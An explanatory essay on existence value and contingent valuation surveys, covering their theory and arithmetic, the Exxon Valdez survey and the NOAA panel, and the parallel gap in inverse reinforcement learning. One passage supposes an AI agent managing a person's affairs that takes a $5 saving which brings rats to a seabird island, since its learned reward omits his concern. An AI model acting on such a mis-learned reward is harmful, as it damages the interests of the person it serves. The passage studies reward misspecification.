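# What existence value surveys teach about preferences that behavior cannot reveal

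## What existence value is and how surveys try to measure it

A person in Ohio may be willing to give up some money so that rats do not wipe out the seabirds on a Pacific island she will never visit. Economists use the term non-use value for what the birds' survival is worth to her apart from any use she makes of them. The part that comes from the birds' existence alone is called existence value. The idea entered economics in 1967, and economists have since tried to measure it mainly through surveys that ask people what they would pay. *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in an OECD cost-benefit manual, cites a 2011 bibliography of these surveys with more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries. Governments use the results to weigh regulations and, more rarely, to claim damages from polluters. Economists still disagree about how much the answers mean.

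### Kinds of value

Use value is what a person gets from fishing in a place, hiking through it or looking at it, while non-use value requires no contact with the place. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the economists Myrick Freeman and Raymond Kopp wrote in the Resources for the Future magazine Resources that people who had never seen Prince William Sound could still feel the damage to it as a loss. The same person can hold both kinds of value. An angler may care about the sound as a fishing ground and also want it to stay wild after he is too old to go.

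Bequest value comes from wanting to leave something to one's children and grandchildren. In formal models, a person's well-being depends partly on theirs, which she does not control. Option value, which the economist Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1964, comes from uncertainty. Someone who does not visit a park now may pay to keep the option of visiting later. Economists did not settle on a precise definition until the early 1980s. Their measure, the option price, is the fixed amount a person would pay to protect the park before knowing whether she will ever visit.

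These categories overlap. Option value concerns future use that may never happen, and in 1989 a US federal court popularized "passive use value", a label that came to cover option, bequest and existence value together. Some researchers have asked people for a total value and then asked them to divide it among motives. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, a handbook chapter on the survey method, advise against this because the share people give to one motive depends on which others are listed and in what order. The problem matters less for people who live thousands of miles from the place being valued and don't plan to visit, since nearly all of their total is non-use value.

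### Krutilla's argument

American conservationists had long been split between followers of the forester Gifford Pinchot, who wanted to manage nature for human use, and those of John Muir, the founder of the Sierra Club, who wanted to protect it from human use. Economists sided with Pinchot. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) describes how John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, changed that, starting from his own earlier work. In 1958, Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared rival plans for damming Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They counted electricity, flood control and navigation, and treated the appeal of the undammed canyon as a consideration outside economic efficiency.

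Krutilla's 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" brought existence value into economics. A dam destroys a wild canyon, so its costs include what the canyon is worth to people who want it left wild. Krutilla wrote that preserving such a place is a significant part of "the real income of many individuals." He had in mind members of groups such as the Sierra Club, and also people who like knowing that wilderness remains but would be "appalled by the prospect of being exposed to it." He added that a decision to preserve a canyon can be reversed later, but a decision to dam it cannot. New technology also keeps providing substitutes for timber and ore, but not for canyons.

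Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that national parks should be funded by user fees, and Hart and Latacz-Lohmann trace both existence value and option value to the effort to answer him. User fees collect nothing from people who are glad a park exists but never visit it. Krutilla suggested working out how large existence value would have to be to change a decision, and then asking whether that amount was plausible. He did not try to measure what these people would pay.

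### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

To put such a value in money, economists look for the change in income that would exactly offset the change in the world. Let *v* stand for a person's well-being, *y* for her income, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the world without and with the seabirds. Willingness to pay (WTP) for saving them is the sum that solves

*v*(*q*₁, *y* − WTP) = *v*(*q*₀, *y*).

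With the birds alive and that much less money, she is exactly as well off as she would have been with the birds gone and her income intact. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the payment that would make up for going without:

*v*(*q*₀, *y* + WTA) = *v*(*q*₁, *y*).

The definitions are silent about motive. Whatever the reason she cares, if she does care, it shows up in *v*.

The two sums can differ greatly. Suppose her well-being is the logarithm of her income plus a fixed bonus *b* if the birds survive, a simple form close to one Carson and Hanemann use. Then WTP is *y*(1 − e^(−*b*)) and WTA is *y*(e^*b* − 1). With an income of $50,000 and a small bonus of 0.01, they come to about $498 and $503. With a bonus of 2, which would make the birds one of the most important things in her life, they come to about $43,000 and $319,000. WTP cannot exceed her income, but WTA has no such limit. Few things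 she could buy would replace a lost species, and Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, a later defense of the method, points out that scarce substitutes cause the gap between the two measures for public goods.

The right measure depends on what people are entitled to. If the public already owns a clean coastal sound and a company pollutes it, researchers should ask how much compensation the public would accept for the loss, as Carson says. They usually ask what people would pay instead, because respondents find an offer of compensation for an oil spill hard to believe. Willingness to pay (WTP) is also the lower number, which is an advantage in a dispute.

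### Why there is no price to look up

A shopper buys bread until another loaf is no longer worth its price to her, so the price reveals something about what bread is worth to her. She cannot buy the survival of a species this way, because everyone gets the same amount of it and no seller can withhold it from those who do not pay. Economists call such a thing a public good. Behavior still reveals something about the value of some public goods. Cleaner air raises house prices, and visitors to a lake spend time and petrol getting there. But existence value may not show up in behavior at all, because a person who holds it may buy and do exactly what she would have done otherwise. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) repeat a saying among economists that "passive use leaves no behavioral trace."

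Machines that learn what people want from their behavior have the same gap. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers the goals that would explain a person's observed behavior, so it cannot detect a wish that changes none of that behavior. A system trained this way could fit its data perfectly and still place no value on the seabirds.

### From ballots to surveys

The proposal to use surveys to value public goods is older than the idea of existence value. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, discussed what he called social goods, such as a beautified landscape. Everyone enjoys the same unit of such a good, so the total value of one more unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. But no market recorded these individual values. Bowen thought voting was the nearest substitute for consumer choice, and that a poll of a representative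 sample could stand in for a vote, with questions asked as if all citizens were voting. He suggested that the poll might even be more accurate, because many people don't vote. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup made much the same case in 1947 for using interviews to value soil conservation.

In 1954, Paul Samuelson argued that each person has a selfish interest in sending "false signals" about how much she wants a public good, in the hope that others will pay for it. He said this would make questionnaires, among other methods, unreliable. The objection kept most economists away from surveys for years. Robert Davis nevertheless used one for his 1963 Harvard dissertation on outdoor recreation in the Maine woods, and he later found that it gave values similar to those inferred from visitors' travel costs.

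Recreation is a use value, though. According to Carson and Hanemann, the most influential early survey to include existence value was a study of haze in the Four Corners region of the American Southwest, published in 1974 by Alan Randall, Berry Ives and Clyde Eastman. The researchers showed people photographs of the view at different levels of pollution and asked how much they would pay for the clearer views. They could not have worked this out from house prices, because everyone in the area shared the same air and looking at the view cost nothing.

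### Inside a contingent valuation question

The method is now called contingent valuation because the values depend, or are contingent, on the situation that the survey describes. Much of a modern questionnaire describes that situation. For the seabirds, an invented case, the description would go roughly like this.

The interviewer explains that rats have reached the island and that, if nobody acts, a species that nests nowhere else will be gone within ten years. She also says what will not change, for instance that related species on other islands are safe, so that people do not answer as though all seabirds were at stake. The wording has to be clear to someone who did not finish high school, which is difficult when the facts come from biologists.

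The survey then describes a program in which the government would send ships to lay poisoned bait, and the birds would recover. Respondents have to find the program credible, because they are voting on it and not on the birds alone. A bird lover who thinks the bait will fail, or who hates the idea of poison, may well vote no.

The survey then describes a payment, which has to be compulsory. If the survey asked for donations, a respondent could want the program and still hope that others would fund it. A tax that everyone pays if the program goes ahead prevents this. The number of payments also matters. When Carson and colleagues were preparing their survey on the Exxon Valdez spill, people in focus groups felt committed to a first payment and perhaps two or three more years of payments, but with longer schedules some expected that the government could change the deal later. The researchers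 chose a single payment.

Finally, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would vote for or against the program if it cost their household, say, $40 in a one-time tax. The researchers randomly assign each respondent one cost from a short list, much as a drug trial gives different groups different doses. Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein introduced this format in 1979.

Earlier surveys had tried to find the exact maximum each person would pay, often by raising or lowering a figure until the answer changed, and the starting figure could influence the result. In one study of water quality, bidding that began at $25 produced the lowest estimate of the four versions tested, and bidding that began at $125 produced the highest. A single yes-or-no question avoids this problem but shows only whether a person's WTP is above or below one amount, so the survey needs many more people. Researchers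 then ask follow-up questions to check what respondents understood and why they voted as they did.

### How votes become dollars

Because each respondent sees a randomly chosen cost, the groups should otherwise be alike. The share voting yes at $40 therefore estimates the share of the whole population whose WTP is at least $40, provided people answer as they would vote. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

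| One-time cost | Voting yes | Share with WTP from this cost up to the next | Contribution to lower-bound mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 70% | 15% | $1.50 |
| $40 | 55% | 10% | $4.00 |
| $80 | 45% | 15% | $12.00 |
| $150 | 30% | 30% (no upper limit) | $45.00 |

The median is the cost at which the vote would tie. Support falls from 55% at $40 to 45% at $80, so a straight line between the two puts the median at $60.

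Estimating the mean takes more assumptions. Carson and Hanemann set out the cautious method, which assigns each person the lowest WTP consistent with the votes. For example, the 15% who would pay $10 but not $40 count as $10 each, the 30% who said yes at $150 count as $150, and the 30% who refused even $10 count as zero. Averaging over all respondents gives $62.50, a lower bound on the mean. Another method is to draw straight lines between the points, starting from 100% support at zero cost, and guess the cost at which support reaches zero. The mean is $96 if that cost is $300 and $201 if it is $1,000, although the votes and the $60 median are the same in both cases.

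The accuracy of these estimates therefore depends heavily on the people who say yes to the highest cost, as Parsons and Myers (2016) stress. They also observe that surveys often seem to end the list of costs too early to capture that end of the curve.

The choice between median and mean is also partly ethical. The median is the largest tax that a majority would approve, so a person with very strong feelings gets one vote like everyone else. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the mean by the number of households and compares the total with a program's cost, so strong feelings count in proportion to how much people would pay. Suppose that saving the seabirds would cost $75 per household. The program would lose the vote and fail a cost-benefit test that used the lower-bound mean, but it would pass comfortably if the analyst assumed that support falls to zero at $300.

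## Why purchases and other choices cannot identify these preferences

The saying that passive use leaves no behavioral trace has a short proof. Let *x* stand for everything a person buys and *q* for the state of a public good, such as whether the seabirds survive. Suppose her well-being is

*T*(*u*(*x*, *q*), *q*),

where *T* rises with *u*. The public good enters twice. Inside *u* it can change what she wants to buy, as when a cleaner lake makes fishing tackle more worth having. In the outer position it matters to her directly. When she goes shopping, *q* is already settled, and because *T* rises with *u*, the affordable basket with the highest *u* also has the highest *T*. She buys that basket however much or little she cares about *q* for its own sake. Hanemann (1993), in *Three Approaches to Defining "Existence" or "Non-Use" Value under Certainty*, a note he first wrote in 1988, concluded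 that an economist with full data on demand can work back to *u* but not to *T*.

Take two people. Ann's well-being is ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂, and Ben's is ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + 0.2*q*. Each has $100 to spend, both goods cost $1, and *q* is 1 if the birds survive and 0 if they don't. Both buy 50 of each good in either case. Ben's willingness to pay to raise *q* from 0 to 1 solves

2 ln((100 − WTP)/2) + 0.2 = 2 ln 50,

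so it is 100(1 − e^(−0.1)), or about $9.50. Ann's is zero. A complete record of what each would buy at every price and income could not tell them apart. Nor would it limit how much Ben might care. If his coefficient were 2, he would give up $63 of his $100 for the birds, and if it were −0.2 he would pay to be rid of them, with the same 50 and 50 in his basket every time.

Ben is an extreme case because *q* affects none of his purchases. An angler's purchases do respond to the quality of a lake, but Carson and Hanemann show that his demand for tackle and trips reveals only the inner function *u*. He may take two more trips a year when the water improves and also care about the lake for its own sake, but we cannot infer from the trips how large that further concern is.

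Brown (2008), in *Preference-Theoretic Weak Complementarity*, describes the gap without using *T*. A person's tastes can be drawn as two maps, one for a world with the birds and one for a world without them. On each map, curves join the baskets she likes equally well. Her purchases in each world can fill in that world's map. But she never gets to choose between a basket with the birds and a basket without them, so her purchases can't show which curve on one map matches which curve on the other. Anyone who wants to value the birds has to supply that matching.

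This problem affects use values too. Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2000), in *What's the Use?*, call the part of value that works through *u* "revealable". But adding any function of *q* to *u* would leave purchases unchanged, so purchase data cannot show where *u* ends and *T* begins. The published version of the paper therefore warns that even ordinary estimates of use value rest on an untestable restriction.

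### Weak complementarity

The usual way to match a person's indifference maps for clean and dirty water relies on an assumption that the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler developed in the early 1970s and named weak complementarity in 1974. It ties the public good to something people buy, such as fishing trips to a lake, and assumes that water quality makes no difference to a person who takes no trips. There must also be some price at which she would stop going. At that price she is equally well off with clean or dirty water, so the two maps meet there. The value of cleaner water is then the amount by which it raises the value of being able to take trips at their actual price. This is the area between her demand curves for trips with clean and dirty water, drawn with her well-being held constant.

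*On Measuring the Value of a Nonmarket Good Using Market Data* (Bullock and Minot, 2006) reworks by computer an example of this from the economist Raymond Palmquist. Well-being is *q* ln(*x*₁ + 1) + ln *x*₂, where we can read *x*₁ as fishing trips, *x*₂ as everything else, and *q* as water quality. With no trips, the first term is zero, so water quality has no effect on well-being, as the assumption requires. For someone with an income of 10 who pays 1 per trip, an improvement in *q* from 5 to 6 is worth 3.00.

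Now suppose she also likes the lake to be clean for its own sake, which adds 0.7*q* to her well-being. She takes the same number of trips as before at every price and income. The analyst still reports 3.00, although her true willingness to pay is about 3.76. The missing 0.76 is non-use value, which the analyst assumed to be zero before seeing any data.

Data can sometimes show that weak complementarity is false. If water quality doesn't matter to people who take no trips, it should not change how they divide their money among other goods. Brown points out that an economist can check this when there are at least three goods. A person who never fishes but buys binoculars after the lake is cleaned up fails the test. Passing proves little, though, since the woman with the extra 0.7*q* would also pass. Weak complementarity may still be a sensible approximation for a small local lake with many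 substitutes, but for a remote species that people value without visiting, it assumes that the disputed value is zero.

### Larson's alternatives

Douglas Larson argued in the early 1990s that economists had given up on behavior as evidence too soon. Weak complementarity is only one possible assumption, and others allow for non-use value. In *Measuring Willingness to Pay for Nonmarket Goods*, Larson (1990) assumed that a person buys some good that is neutral to *q*, meaning that a change in *q* would not affect her purchases of the good if her income were adjusted to keep her exactly as well off as before. Without that adjustment, any change in her purchases when *q* improves must come from her being, in effect, richer. Suppose a cleaner lake leads her to spend $2 more on restaurant meals, and an extra $100 of income would lead her to spend $20 more. If meals are neutral, the cleaner lake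 is worth $10 to her.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the neutrality condition. If the lake makes eating out more attractive and accounts for $1 of the extra $2, the lake is worth only $5. Her purchases cannot show which value is right, because they would include the extra $2 either way. The formula gives zero for Ben, whose spending on both goods is the same with or without the birds. Larson acknowledged that conditions of this kind "cannot be verified" and that the analyst has to assume them.

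Larson's bass-fishing example shows how much the choice matters. Bullock and Minot recalculated it under weak neutrality, a version of the assumption that applies only at the price where fishing stops, and got a use value of −$7.69 and a non-use value of $10.11. Their program can also run under weak complementarity with the same demand curve, but it then leaves non-use value at zero instead of calculating it.

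Larson (1992), in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, wrote that the non-use term is "essentially unconstrained" until the analyst adds information, so his approach could produce any figure that a survey could. He saw that as an advantage because the two methods could check each other. But an approach that can reproduce any survey result is a weak check unless there are independent grounds for its assumptions. *Implications of a Weaker Form of Complementarity* relaxes Mäler's condition and derives only an upper bound on willingness to pay when a good has both use and existence value. That bound also depends on accepting the relaxed condition.

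More fundamentally, Larson doubted that people like Ben exist. People allocate time as well as money, and he asked whether someone who changes neither in response to *q* can meaningfully be better or worse off. He added that such a person would not even take the time to answer a survey. This reasoning seems too hasty, because a person can care about a distant event and have nothing useful to do about it, and people answer an interviewer because they are asked, which need not depend on the state of the birds. Larson may well be right that most real concern affects behavior in some way, perhaps by leading someone to spend an evening watching a film about seabirds. But we would learn from that evening about the viewer's taste for such films, and what the birds' survival is worth to her would still depend on *T*.

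### Donations, memberships and votes

Besides buying things, people give money to conservation groups, join them and vote for parks. An economist who distrusts surveys might prefer to count those acts, because a donation, unlike an ordinary purchase, is at least aimed at the public good.

Donations can fail to reveal these preferences because, as Samuelson pointed out, each person gains by leaving the cost to others. Suppose a million people like Ben could save the seabirds for $2 million, and each dollar adds one two-millionth to the birds' chance of survival. Together they would pay about $9.5 million, far more than the program costs. But a dollar from Ben alone buys an improvement worth only about $0.000005 to him. He and the others therefore keep their money, and Ben's donation is zero, the same as Ann's.

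People do give, which suggests that this account is incomplete. The economist James Andreoni proposed around 1990 that donors also get a "warm glow", a satisfaction from the act of giving itself. One of his reasons was that donors who cared only about the total raised would give a dollar less for every dollar the government took from them in tax and gave to the same cause. Studies have generally found that donors reduce their gifts by less than this.

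Warm glow explains the gifts but makes them poor evidence of how much people value the birds' survival. If Ann gets a glow worth 0.2 ln(1 + *g*) from a gift of size *g*, she now donates about $8, though she would pay nothing for the birds' survival as such. Ben, who would pay $9.50 for it, still donates nothing. Ranking them by their donations would get the order backwards. In practice the glow probably depends in part on believing that the money does some good, so gifts carry some information about existence value. But they provide neither a lower nor an upper bound on it, because free riding pulls them below it and warm glow can push them above it. Membership fees are also hard to interpret because they often buy a magazine, guided walks and company.

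Votes are better evidence than purchases. In a referendum on saving the birds for a $5 tax, people choose between keeping the birds and keeping the money. Ben votes yes and Ann votes no. Their votes provide the comparison between Brown's two maps that shopping never does, so the separability result does not rule out learning from votes.

But most species never appear on a ballot. When one does, voters are shown a single cost, and only the vote totals are reported. In elections for office, a vote for a candidate who would protect the birds is also a vote for everything else the candidate stands for. One vote also almost never decides the result, so a voter can express support for nature with little risk that their vote will make them pay for it. Researchers have used the few suitable referendums mainly to check survey answers. Hanemann concluded that measuring the hidden part of value requires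 a "real or simulated" market for the public good, and for most such goods only a simulated one is available.

### The same gap in inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers have met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which represents a person's goals as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action. IRL assumes that she acts to make her total expected reward large, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with the methods economists use to study repeated choices and find that in both fields, many reward functions fit the same behavior.

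A study that may be the largest of its kind used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Suppose some of those travelers also care whether seabirds survive. None of their routes affects the birds' chances of survival, so data from another billion trips would not reveal that preference.

The proof for other choices resembles the one for shopping. Let part of a person's reward, *r*(*e*), depend only on events *e* that her actions do not affect, and let *V*(*e*) be the expected total of that part from now on. *V*(*e*) is the same whatever she does next, so it adds the same amount to the value of every action and does not change their ranking. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves this for a person who always acts optimally. This helps someone training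 a robot, because the robot can ignore such rewards and still learn the best behavior.

IRL often assumes that people make mistakes but choose better actions more often. In the standard model, the probability of an action with value *Q* is proportional to e^(*βQ*), where a larger *β* means fewer mistakes. How often someone takes the worse of two routes is evidence of how much worse she thinks it is, but not of how much she values the birds. Adding *V*(*e*) to every *Q* multiplies every term by the same factor, e^(*βV*(*e*)), which cancels when the terms are turned into probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains more generally that such behavior depends only on differences in value between actions.

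Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out to describe everything about a reward function that behavior cannot determine, even with unlimited data. Two kinds of change to a reward function matter here. Potential shaping adds reward when a person enters a situation and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. Redistribution moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two reward functions produce the same noisily rational behavior if and only if these two changes can turn one into the other.

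Concern for the birds fits this description. If *γ* is the discount factor and *e*′ is the next event, then

*r*(*e*) = *V*(*e*) − *γ*E[*V*(*e*′)],

which is potential shaping averaged over what happens next. The equation lets us treat *r* this way only because the average of *V*(*e*′) is the same for every action she could take.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms this limit and stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model itself, so a better estimator cannot remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behavior also leaves open the rewards for situations that never arise while the person is being observed. If rats have never reached an island during her lifetime, that may be a second reason her behavior doesn't reveal her preferences about it.

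### How algorithms fill the gap

An algorithm has to return some reward function, so it needs a way to choose among those that fit. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the first IRL algorithms in 2000, noticed that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. They therefore looked for rewards that made the observed behavior clearly better than the alternatives, and added a penalty for large rewards. A rule like this makes sense for copying a skill, but it also tends to drop concerns that don't affect behavior, much as weak complementarity does.

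Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not, in general, identify her preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that if we do not know how rational she is, her behavior fits very different combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. For example, a person who perfectly pursues a goal acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for reaching it. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that some badly wrong combinations are about as simple as the true one. Their problem is broader than Ben's because it affects even goals that influence behavior.

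Even a known departure from the standard model can make preferences hard to infer. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people whose preferences shift as rewards get closer, such as someone who buys a gym membership intending to exercise but prefers to go home when it is time to exercise. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot learn enough from such people to determine the best course of action for them. By contrast, a reward learned from Ben's purchases would be a good guide to his shopping.

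The utility function inferred from Ben's purchases stops being a good guide when an agent acting for him has choices he never had. Suppose an AI agent manages Ben's affairs and can choose a shipping contract that saves him $5 but will bring rats to the island. The agent has learned ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ from his purchases, so it takes the $5, but Ben would have needed about $10.50 to make up for the loss of the birds. The average of *V*(*e*′) in the equation for *r*(*e*) used to cancel, but it now differs between the two contracts and determines which one is better for him.

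This error would not affect the goal of much current research. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), for instance, looks for a reward function that approximately reproduces how the players respond to each other, rather than the exact one. Skalse and colleagues explain that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The shipping contract does not meet this condition, because Ann's and Ben's reward functions both fit the purchases but lead to different contracts.

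Other work that Skalse and colleagues cite has found that watching people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. For Ben, though, at least one of those environments would have to let him affect the birds. Otherwise, someone can describe the two outcomes and ask him which he prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgments of which outputs are better, could in principle include such a question. His answer would be a stated preference, and the trainer would have to decide how much to trust it.

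## The Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon surveys

In 1989, how much to trust such answers became a legal question. Shortly after midnight on March 24, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. It was the largest tanker spill in US history, but the sound is remote and relatively few people used it for recreation. One estimate put the lost recreation at about $4 million. Exxon would owe the public far more if non-use losses counted in court and somebody could measure them.

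Later that year, a federal appeals court ruled in Ohio v. Department of the Interior that government agencies could claim for lost non-use value when they sued polluters. The 1980 Superfund law had allowed agencies to bring these suits as trustees for the public's natural resources. As Carson and colleagues explain, the court also rejected the Interior Department's ranking of valuation methods, which put contingent valuation at the bottom. The ruling made large claims possible because so many people can have a non-use loss. For example, a loss worth $30 to each of 90 million households comes to $2.7 billion.

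Exxon's liability was still uncertain because maritime law might have limited it to the value of the ship and its cargo. Congress removed that doubt for future spills with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

### Alaska's survey

The State of Alaska hired a team led by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell to estimate the non-use loss. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), the team's report to the state's attorney general, describes 18 months of preparation. The team began with focus groups in July 1989, then ran four pilot surveys, which reached 720 people in California, Ohio and Georgia. Nobody in the first pilot would pay $1,000, so the team concentrated on much lower amounts. Two of the pilots compared paying through a tax with paying through higher oil prices. The team chose the tax because it produced similar or lower values and because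 Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made fuel prices unstable.

The national survey began in January 1991. Interviewers visited a random sample of 1,423 occupied homes and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. By chance, the sample contained no households in Alaska. Few respondents would ever have fished or boated in the sound, so almost all the value they reported was non-use value.

Each interview took about 40 minutes, nearly half of it spent describing the spill and the program. Respondents heard that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the bird populations to recover within three to five years. Their answers therefore concerned a few years of damage to a wild place, not the value of any species' continued existence.

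The interviewer then said that another spill like this one was almost certain within ten years unless the government acted. Under the proposed program, two large Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the sound and, if it ran aground, keep the oil from spreading. The program would end after ten years, when all tankers would have double hulls. Oil companies would pay a special tax to help fund it, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax.

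Just before the vote, the interviewer read out reasons other people had given for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money. Each respondent then voted at one of four costs, and voted again at a higher or lower one.

| One-time cost | Voted for | Next cost after a yes | Next cost after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 67% | $30 | $5 |
| $30 | 52% | $60 | $10 |
| $60 | 51% | $120 | $30 |
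| $120 | 34% | $250 | $60 |

When theory and good survey practice did not favor one design over another, the team chose the one likely to give a lower value. It showed no photographs of oiled birds, used the low end of scientists' damage estimates and counted "not sure" as a no. People who had voted yes but did not feel strongly could change their votes, and ten did. The team also asked about willingness to pay, which is lower than willingness to accept.

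Respondents seem to have answered with some care. Support fell as the cost rose, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more, and only three respondents agreed to an amount above 2% of their income. But many did not fully accept what they were told. About a third doubted that the escort ships would prevent all or most of the damage, and nearly half expected the next spill to be more or less harmful than the last. Carson and colleagues estimated that median willingness to pay would have fallen from $30 to $27 if everyone had pictured the same damage, and risen to $42 if everyone had believed that the ships would work. Adjusting for people who protested that Exxon should pay would also raise the median.

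### From votes to billions of dollars

The team used each person's two votes to estimate how many people fell between each pair of costs. The cautious calculation then runs as follows:

| Lowest amount consistent with votes | Share of people | Contribution to mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 28.6% | $0 |
| $5 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
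| $120 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

Apart from rounding, these contributions add up to the published lower-bound mean of $53.60. Fewer than one person in eleven would pay $250, but this group accounts for about two-fifths of the mean.

Fitting a smooth curve to the votes instead gave a median of $30.30 and a mean of $97.18. Allowing for a group who would pay nothing improved the fit and lowered the mean to $79.20.

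To get a national total, the researchers multiplied these figures by 90,838,000, the number of English-speaking households. The original report used a median of $31, slightly above the later estimate, for a total of $2.8 billion. The lower-bound mean gives $4.87 billion, the mean of $79.20 gives $7.19 billion, and the highest mean would give about $8.8 billion. Even $2.8 billion is 700 times the estimate of lost recreation.

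The report used the median because it hardly depends on the choice of curve fitted to the responses. But a national total requires the mean, which was higher, so Carson and colleagues presented $2.8 billion as a lower bound. That description is fair if people answered as they would really have voted, but the calculation cannot show whether they did.

The second votes also pulled the median down. Using first votes alone, the median in the 1992 report was $41.44. About half of the people first asked about $60 agreed to pay it, but only 26% of those first asked about $30 went on to agree to $60. The first cost therefore affected the answer to the second question. Carson and colleagues suggest that people who had accepted one price suspected the government of planning to waste the extra money. The lower-bound mean changed less, falling by less than $2 when the second votes were left out.

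### The repeat in 1993

Two years after the original survey, the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago put the same questions to new households in 12 areas of the country. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) compares the results using first votes only. The lower-bound mean was $52.80 in 1991 and $52.81 in 1993.

The match to the cent is partly luck, because the 1993 figure had a margin of error of about $8 either way. Prices had also risen by about 6%, so the value had fallen slightly after inflation, though by no more than chance could explain. Still, the questionnaire produced much the same result with different people and longer after the spill. This rules out a passing wave of anger as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out a biased question, which could have produced the same result both times.

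The researchers also tested whether people were voting yes to please the interviewer. Some respondents marked a paper ballot and put it in a sealed box, which made no significant difference to the votes at any of the four costs. Offering people the option of not voting made no significant difference either. With both changes together, the votes differed significantly only at $10.

### The 1991 settlement

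Alaska and the federal government settled with Exxon in 1991 for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution. Exxon had also spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration. The public's case never went to trial, so no judge or jury ruled on the survey's $2.8 billion estimate, although people often describe the survey as the basis of a court award. Private claims by businesses and individuals continued separately for years. The settlement is not good evidence for or against the survey, since the parties could have had many reasons to agree on $1 billion.

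After the spill, the Coast Guard introduced an escort program much like the one in the survey, and justified its cost using a damage figure about the size of Exxon's settlement. In October 1992, a tanker had steering trouble after leaving Valdez and came within about 100 feet of the rocks before its escort ship pushed it clear.

### Exxon's research program

*Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017) describes how Exxon chose to attack contingent valuation itself rather than criticize Alaska's figure and propose a smaller one. If the method could not measure non-use value, Alaska would have no estimate to support its claim.

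Exxon paid for a large body of research, which economists presented at a conference in Washington in April 1992. Jerry Hausman, an economist at MIT, edited the papers as a book the following year. Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard reported that different ways of asking people to value the same good gave different values. Other papers reported that stated values hardly changed with the number of birds saved, or that the value stated for several wilderness areas together did not equal the sum of the values stated for each. The method's defenders replied that these results came from the poor surveys Exxon's researchers had used, which included open-ended questions that are hard to answer, and not from the method itself.

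Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing markets*, describes a conference with tightly controlled discussion and much bad feeling. He adds that he was working with three of the Exxon-funded researchers in those years. Exxon had settled by the time of the conference, but the research still mattered to the company because the Oil Pollution Act required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing damage from future spills. Those rules would affect every oil company.

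### The NOAA panel

NOAA asked six experts whether contingent valuation could measure non-use value reliably enough for these rules. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics, chaired the panel. The other members were the economists Edward Leamer, Paul Portney and Roy Radner, and the survey researcher Howard Schuman. Solow and Schuman had earlier advised the team that made Alaska's survey but were not responsible for its decisions.

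In January 1993, Arrow, Solow and colleagues concluded in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* that a well-made survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". They rejected the claim that such surveys contain no useful information. They accepted that people tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical, and knew of no formula to correct for it. A court would have to weigh a survey alongside expert testimony and other evidence, as it does with other kinds of damages.

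This approval came with many conditions. Researchers should interview a random sample, preferably in person, and ask for a vote on a program with a stated cost. Right before the vote, they should remind people of similar places that remain undamaged. They should let people decline to vote, ask everyone why they voted as they did, and repeat the survey at different times. When the right design is unclear, they should choose the one likely to give a lower value.

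The panel thought that even the best surveys did not do enough to keep people aware of other things they could buy, or to separate the value of a program from the warm glow of supporting it. It also placed the burden of proof on the researchers. It would judge a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, misunderstood the task or disbelieved the description of recovery, if their votes went unexplained, or if the survey's values showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult".

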